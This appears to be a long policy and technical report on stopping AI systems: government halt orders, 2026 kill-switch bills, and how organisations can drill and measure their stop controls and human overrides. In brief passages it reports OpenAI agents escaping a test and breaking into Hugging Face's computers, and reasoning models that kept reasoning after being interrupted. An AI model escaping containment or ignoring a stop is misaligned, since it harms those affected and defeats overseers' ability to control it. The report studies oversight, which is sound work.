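The halt was much broader than the problem. The government was worried about one weakness, but its order distinguished people by nationality, which had nothing to do with whether they would exploit that weakness. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it for defence. In the government's favour, a broad halt may be the only quick option until somebody has built a narrower one. If Anthropic had been able to block one type of use or one group of customers, it could have kept the rest of the service running. Companies that want to avoid total shutdowns therefore have good reason to build such controls in advance.

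The way access was restored was the best part of the episode. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated weakness, the government checked it, and the company restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Grounded aircraft return to service in a similar way, once the repair is proven. But no law required this process, so the next company can't count on the same treatment.

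Nobody outside the government can tell whether the stop was justified, because the directive and the reasons for it remain secret. Nobody could therefore settle who should answer for it if it was wrongful. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The proposals of 2026

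The most detailed proposal for such a process is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence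 officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers, but the bill might not have covered that break-in. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents had escaped from a test. It also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the agents were using a model that OpenAI had not released. If the bill's revenue condition applies to each model separately, the department could not have acted against Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

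The bill does fairly well on Perez's four questions. It names the authority and lists several kinds of halt. One of these, suspending a single pattern of use, might have made the June withdrawal much narrower. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model and its records when the department orders a stop. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get an answer within five days, and then go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force during the reconsideration. But the department could act only after an incident, and the bill sets no time limit for the order and no conditions for restarting.

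At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, a House Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act faster by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, as The Express Tribune reports in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Another Republican, Rand Paul, objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Bolt (2026) agrees with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, the failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

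Other proposals had made little progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, or Josh Hawley's safety bill. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Representative Tom Kean has introduced his own kill-switch bill, which Feldgoise and colleagues still listed as a proposal in mid-November.

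California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September. His announcement describes it as a way to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". This is a step towards a power to order a stop, but a federal law that overrode state rules could limit how far California gets. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

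The British government has refused to create a kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). Hale quotes the argument that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems "created in the US".

### For and against a public stopping power

Companies often have commercial reasons not to stop their own systems. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation tells Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build, because a shutdown costs money and helps competitors. The company also usually runs the tests that would show whether a stop is necessary. A public authority doesn't lose sales by ordering a stop, so it can act on evidence that a company would prefer to study further.

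An authority can also make several companies act together. When the Conficker worm, a malicious program, spread across the internet from November 2008, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone" to help, because members would have left if it had tried. Stopping an agent that runs on one company's servers, uses another's model and acts through a third's accounts could require the same cooperation within hours.

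Besides, governments can stop AI systems even without a new legal power. The June directive used a law written for another purpose. Soon afterwards OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request, under protest, even though its agreements with the government were voluntary. A statute could at least require reasons, a time limit and a review. This is a good argument for a statute only if the statute limits official power as well as granting it.

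Opponents fear that officials would misuse the power, for example by threatening a company that had criticised them or halting a service to suppress what people say on it. This concern is realistic, since Perez finds that China designed its provisions mainly to control information. Secrecy makes misuse easier, as the June directive shows, because outsiders can't tell a real emergency from a pretext. Independent review reduces the risk only if judges see the evidence and can act quickly. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is still dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

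A halt can also hurt people who rely on the system. If the government withdraws a model that a hospital uses to sort emergency patients, some patients may wait too long. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be required to keep a minimum service going without AI, and finds no existing law that requires this. The Lieu–Moran bill would have the department consider requiring companies to switch to a backup or an earlier version. This objection would be much weaker if such backups existed. Until they do, officials have to weigh the harm to patients when considering a halt, and that harm may make a narrow restriction better than a shutdown.

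The British objection concerns systems that run abroad. The American directive affected users everywhere because Anthropic is an American company and controls access to its models. Britain could not do the same to a model on American servers, so a British switch would do little to prevent an American company from building a dangerous system. But a government can order a hospital or a bank in its own country to stop using a system, wherever the servers are. The objection is therefore much stronger against a switch meant to prevent superintelligence than against a power to halt harmful uses at home.

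On balance, there is a good case for giving a public authority a narrow power to stop systems already in use, with orders that expire soon, are reviewed quickly and are publicly explained where possible. A power to shut down whole models is harder to justify without independent evaluators and working backups, because a mistake would affect far more people. Some emergencies might still be serious enough to warrant such a shutdown, and a government without a statute for them will probably use whatever law it can find.

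### Rules for a single organisation

An organisation doesn't have to wait for lawmakers to answer the six questions. The benefits office could adopt these rules for its fraud software:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What can the office halt? | New suspensions, while all payments continue |
| Who may halt it? | Any clerk for one night, and a manager for longer |
| On what evidence? | For a clerk, a reasonable suspicion. For a manager, more than 100 suspensions in a night or three successful appeals on the same ground |
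| Whose knowledge counts? | That of clerks, claimants and the supplier |
| When may it restart? | When a manager and somebody from outside the team agree that the fault is gone |
| Who answers for a wrongful stop? | The office, unless somebody acted in bad faith |

A clerk needs less evidence to stop the software for one night than a manager needs to stop it for a month. A needless one-night halt only delays about 20 suspensions by a day, while a month without the software could let hundreds of fraudulent claims through.

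If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the office may have the authority to stop it but no way to do so. The contract should state how quickly the supplier must act, who answers the phone at night, and that only the office can approve a restart. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, but the agreement doesn't have to cover stopping the system. The office should also ask what would happen if a government ordered the supplier to withdraw the model. The office would lose the software without warning, perhaps the night before it has to make Thursday's payments.

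## Testing an intervention channel and measuring whether it works

The benefits office now has rules about who may halt its fraud software, but someone still has to press the stop button to find out whether it works. The manager's login may have expired, or the supplier may have moved the scoring to a server that the button doesn't reach.

Few organisations seem to test whether they can stop their AI systems. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour. But according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI that their organisation tested regularly. So at least a fifth of the respondents believed they could halt a system within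 an hour but had no regularly tested process for doing it. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed. Some of them may have had nothing to do with AI systems, but colleagues would probably turn to people in these jobs in an emergency.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares auditing by checklist with testing whether overseers catch a system's mistakes. One item on its hypothetical checklist is a stop button, which an office could truthfully tick even if the button changes only a status column. Tests with real overseers give better evidence, but they take money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest adding such tests where a checklist leaves doubt. That seems too cautious for testing a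 stop, because a drill costs little and no checklist can replace it. They also warn that almost any arrangement can look like the best possible one in hindsight, so the office should write down what counts as a pass before it starts testing.

### The test in order

1. Trace every control on the screen to the effect it changes.
2. Check who can use it at three in the morning.
3. Plant a fault and let staff respond.
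4. Time the interval from the command to the system's last effect.
5. Confirm that the system has reached a safe state.
6. Restart it.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the system.

Tracing a control means following it from the screen all the way to the claimant. In the benefits office, an engineer might find this:

| Control | What it changes | What changes for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
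| "Restore payment" | The instruction in Thursday's payment run | The money arrives |
| "Mark as reviewed" | A status column on the screen | Nothing |
| "Pause scoring" | The scoring program, once it has finished its current batch | No suspension in later batches |
| "Report a problem" | An inbox that nobody reads | Nothing |

The "Mark as reviewed" and "Report a problem" buttons have no effect. The office should repair, relabel or remove them, because a clerk who presses one may believe it has helped. The engineer should also list everything the software does and look for a control that could prevent each action. If the software passes names to fraud investigators and no control can withdraw a name, this check will reveal a gap that testing the buttons on the screen would miss.

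Testers can easily stop tracing too early. For example, a test that ended at a data centre's grid connection would miss the backup power that Colgan and colleagues describe.

The software scores claims overnight, so a fault is likely to begin when the office is empty. The tester should ring the number on the rota at 3 a.m. and ask whoever answers to log in and open the stop page. This will reveal an expired password, a deputy who has left, or a supplier's helpline that doesn't open until nine. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other. The rota should therefore name one person for each hour, and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer within five minutes.

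### Running the drill

To plant the fault without any loss to real claimants, the office can invent 40 claimants with hospital addresses, give them bank accounts that belong to the office, and let the software suspend their payments. The tester then watches whether a clerk notices and what the clerk does.

A drill on a separate copy of the software is safer, but the button may work on the copy and fail on the live system. The office should rehearse on the copy first, then repeat the drill on the live system while someone who can end the drill stands by. Staff should know that drills happen but not when. They also need an agreed phrase that means "this is real", in case a genuine fault occurs during a drill.

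Suppose the clerk presses "pause scoring" at 2:10. The screen shows "paused" four seconds later, but the program finishes its batch at 2:14 and the last suspension letter leaves the mail queue at 2:31. The time to halt is 21 minutes, which has to fit within the time budget. To find the last effect, the tester has to read the logs of the payment system and the mail server, and keep watching for a while after activity seems to have stopped.

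AI models can also seem to stop before they actually do. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, models often kept reasoning in the answer itself. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments. Someone who timed only the reasoning section would have wrongly recorded that the model stopped quickly.

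Testers need a definition of the safe state before they can confirm that a system has reached it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where a group working on hiring software listed defining this state as one of the difficulties, because such software doesn't act in real time. The benefits office can define its safe state by effects: no new suspensions, no new letters, and payments that go out on Thursday. The tester should check each of these at its source, including the invented claimants' bank accounts on Thursday.

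Restarting the software can itself cause harm, because it may release all the suspensions it was holding or score several nights' claims at once. The tester should check that only the right people can restart it, compare the first night's suspensions with the usual number, and delete the invented claimants.

### Published tests of stopping AI

An organisation can adapt published methods for testing whether a single agent or model stops. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an agent has to check the health of a server and write a summary. After its first or second command, the researchers order it to halt, either in the output of its own command or in a message in the conversation. The researchers count the agent as having stopped only if it issues no further commands and says why it stopped.

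This standard is suitably strict, and the agent always has work left when the order arrives, so it has something to gain by ignoring the order. But the test only measures whether a model obeys, so an office also has to test the stop it would use if the model didn't, such as revoking its credentials. The researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models, so anyone who adopts the method should run it on the agent they use.

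*DuplexLedger* (2026) measures how long voice assistants keep talking after an interruption. It reports the median stopping time, the time within which 90% of stops happened, and the share of stops that happened within 0.8 seconds. The 90% figure is useful because an average can hide slow stops.

The benchmark excludes samples without a valid stop time from these averages. This is reasonable because it also reports how many samples were usable, but an office that reported only such averages could hide its worst failures. If eight of ten drills halt the software in two minutes and the other two never halt it, the average recorded time is still two minutes. A report on drills should therefore begin with how many drills failed to halt the software.

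### How often to repeat the test

Process plants have long had to test shutdown systems they rarely use. The valve that shuts off the chemicals to a reactor may stay open for years. If it has rusted in place, nobody may find out until the reactor overheats. Staff therefore run proof tests, which check the shutdown system for hidden faults. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, the time between tests depends on how reliable the shutdown has to be.

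Let λ be the number of hidden faults per year and *T* the number of years between tests. A hidden fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. If faults are rare, the chance that the stop is broken when somebody needs it is about

λ × *T* ÷ 2

Suppose a hidden fault disables the benefits office's stop once in ten years. If the office tests the stop every year, the chance that it is broken when it is needed is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the office would have to test the stop about every ten weeks.

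Fully testing a shutdown valve often requires halting the plant, so operators tend to schedule the test for planned maintenance. Between full tests, they may move the valve only part of the way. This reveals whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it can close completely.

The benefits office can do something similar by restoring one invented claimant's payment every week and holding a full drill once a year. If the weekly check finds 60% of hidden faults, the chance that the stop is broken falls from 5% to about 2%. Nearly all of that 2% comes from faults that only the drill can find.

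The formula applies to faults that arise at a steady rate, such as rust. Software faults tend to appear after a new version, a new supplier or a reorganised rota, so the office also has to test after every change. For a small change, it can trace the affected controls and run the weekly check. A new version of the scoring program or a new team on the night rota requires a full drill.

### What the override rate leaves out

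A drill shows whether a control works, but it is harder to measure whether people use the control well in ordinary work. The override rate is the easiest figure for offices to get, but they can learn very little from it.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions to pay or suspend, and 500 of them are wrong. Staff override 300 decisions, of which 200 were wrong and 100 were right.

| | Software was wrong | Software was right | Total |
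|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode it | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Staff left it alone | 300 | 9,400 | 9,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The staff catch 200 of the 500 errors (40%), and 200 of their 300 overrides (67%) are right. The other 100 overrides reverse correct decisions and create new errors. Together with the 300 errors the staff miss, that leaves 400 errors, down from 500. The override rate of 3% doesn't measure how many errors the staff catch or how many of their overrides are right.

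Three other offices use the same software, which again makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden | 200 | 100 | 200 | 30 |
| Right decisions overridden | 100 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | 20% | 40% | 6% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 67% | 33% | 29% | 100% |
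| Errors left at the end | 400 | 600 | 800 | 470 |

Office B has the same override rate as office A, but its staff make the results worse. Office C catches as many errors as office A but still ends up with twice as many errors. In office D every override is right, but the staff intervene so rarely that they hardly help.

Overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly concludes that tests of people who work with AI have to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

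*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. But an override rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't prove that staff are doing well, because they may be reversing correct decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases.

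Counting errors can also mislead, because some errors do more harm than others. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose all 300 overrides in office B restored payments. Each of the 100 correct overrides spares a family £400 of harm, and each of the 200 wrong ones loses the office £150. The staff prevent £40,000 of harm and cause £30,000, so they reduce harm by £10,000 overall even though the number of errors rises.

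If a right override prevents harm *B* and a wrong one causes harm *C*, overriding is worthwhile when the share of right overrides is greater than

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Here that is 150 ÷ 550, or 27%, and office B reaches 33%.

### Other measures

A short time to halt means little if it's measured only from the stop command, because staff may have taken an hour to notice the fault. A drill at noon also doesn't show how long a halt would take at night.

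An office should compare its false stops with the faults that staff failed to stop, and not aim for zero false stops. An office with none may have clerks with excellent judgement, or clerks who are afraid to press the button. If a needless one-night halt costs £500 and a fault that nobody stops costs £20,000, the office should accept up to 40 false stops for each fault that staff halt.

A reversal works only if it reaches the person harmed in time. Suppose 120 of office A's 200 corrections reversed wrongful suspensions, and 90 of those claimants had their money by Thursday. The screen would show 120 payments restored, even though 30 of those people had missed a payment. Even if all 120 had been paid on time, that figure would leave out everyone whose wrongful suspension was never reversed. If the software had wrongly suspended 320 people in total, the office would have helped 90 of them in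 time, or 28%.

The clerks' own reports of how carefully they check are weak evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers supervising an AI agent, separates how well people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. A staff survey measures only the first, and a log of opened files measures only the second.

The office also needs to know how much human review a system needs, which its accuracy alone may not show. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, in which the success rate of human review is either measured or openly stated as an assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports one result from *READY or Not*. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points when they worked alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of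 its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, or 96 hours at six minutes each.

The most direct way to measure whether oversight works is to compare results with and without it. A working group at the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues also proposed this. If office A records what the software would have done in each case, it can compare the 500 errors the software would have made alone with the 400 made when staff oversee it. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, which requires people and the system together to do better than either alone. Office A would fail this standard if its staff would have made only 350 errors without the software.

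### Finding the errors that nobody caught

Most of these calculations depend on the figure of 500 errors, which a real office doesn't know. It sees the decisions its staff reversed and the ones people complained about. It can estimate the remaining errors with random audits, delayed outcomes or planted cases, but each method has its own bias.

In a random audit, experienced staff re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has questioned. As in an appeal, they should reach their own conclusion before they see the score. The EDPS advises examining high-risk cases more heavily and making sure the sample covers different groups of people, since software may do badly on a group that a small sample misses.

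Heavier sampling of some cases requires a correction afterwards. Suppose the software suspended 1,000 claims and paid 9,000. Auditors examine 200 of each and find 64 wrong suspensions and four wrong payments. That is 68 errors in 400 cases, or 17%, but suspensions are heavily over-represented. The proper estimate scales up each group separately:

1,000 × 64/200 + 9,000 × 4/200 = 320 + 180 = 500

The true error rate is therefore about 5%. The figure for payments is much less certain because it rests on only four cases. The real number of wrong payments could plausibly be from about 70 to 450.

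Audits tend to underestimate errors because auditors miss some too. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that checking logs for past errors works only if the procedure can establish what happened, and that people who review the events themselves still overlook mistakes. If auditors recognise four errors in five, an audit figure of 500 means the true number is about 625. An audit also comes too late to prevent harm in the cases it examines, though the office can still repay people.

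Delayed outcomes, such as the results of fraud investigations, don't depend on an auditor's opinion. But the office investigates mostly the claims that the software suspended, so when the software pays a fraudulent claim, that decision will usually keep looking correct. The office can reduce this bias by investigating a few paid claims chosen at random. Someone who is too ill to answer the investigator's letter may also look like a fraudster, so the office can record unanswered letters separately from proven fraud. The supplier may also have changed the software by the time the results arrive.

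When the office plants test cases, it knows the right answers from the start. The EDPS describes a method from X-ray security screening called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they caught or missed each one. This measures how well operators check and keeps them alert when real threats are rare.

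Planted cases measure the share of errors that staff catch, and the office can use that share to estimate the total. If clerks catch 40% of the planted errors and have caught 200 real ones, there were probably about 500 real errors:

200 ÷ 0.4 = 500

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are obvious and clerks catch 80% of them, the same calculation gives 250, half the true number. The design of *Looks Fine to Me* helps with this because it mixes tasks that contain a blatant defect, tasks that contain a silent one and tasks that contain none. The tasks without a defect also show how often people "correct" something that was right.

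The methods are most useful together because their errors have different causes. If the office estimates 500 errors from an audit and 250 from the planted cases, the planted cases were probably too easy. The office can make the next set of planted cases from real errors that the clerks missed and the audit found.
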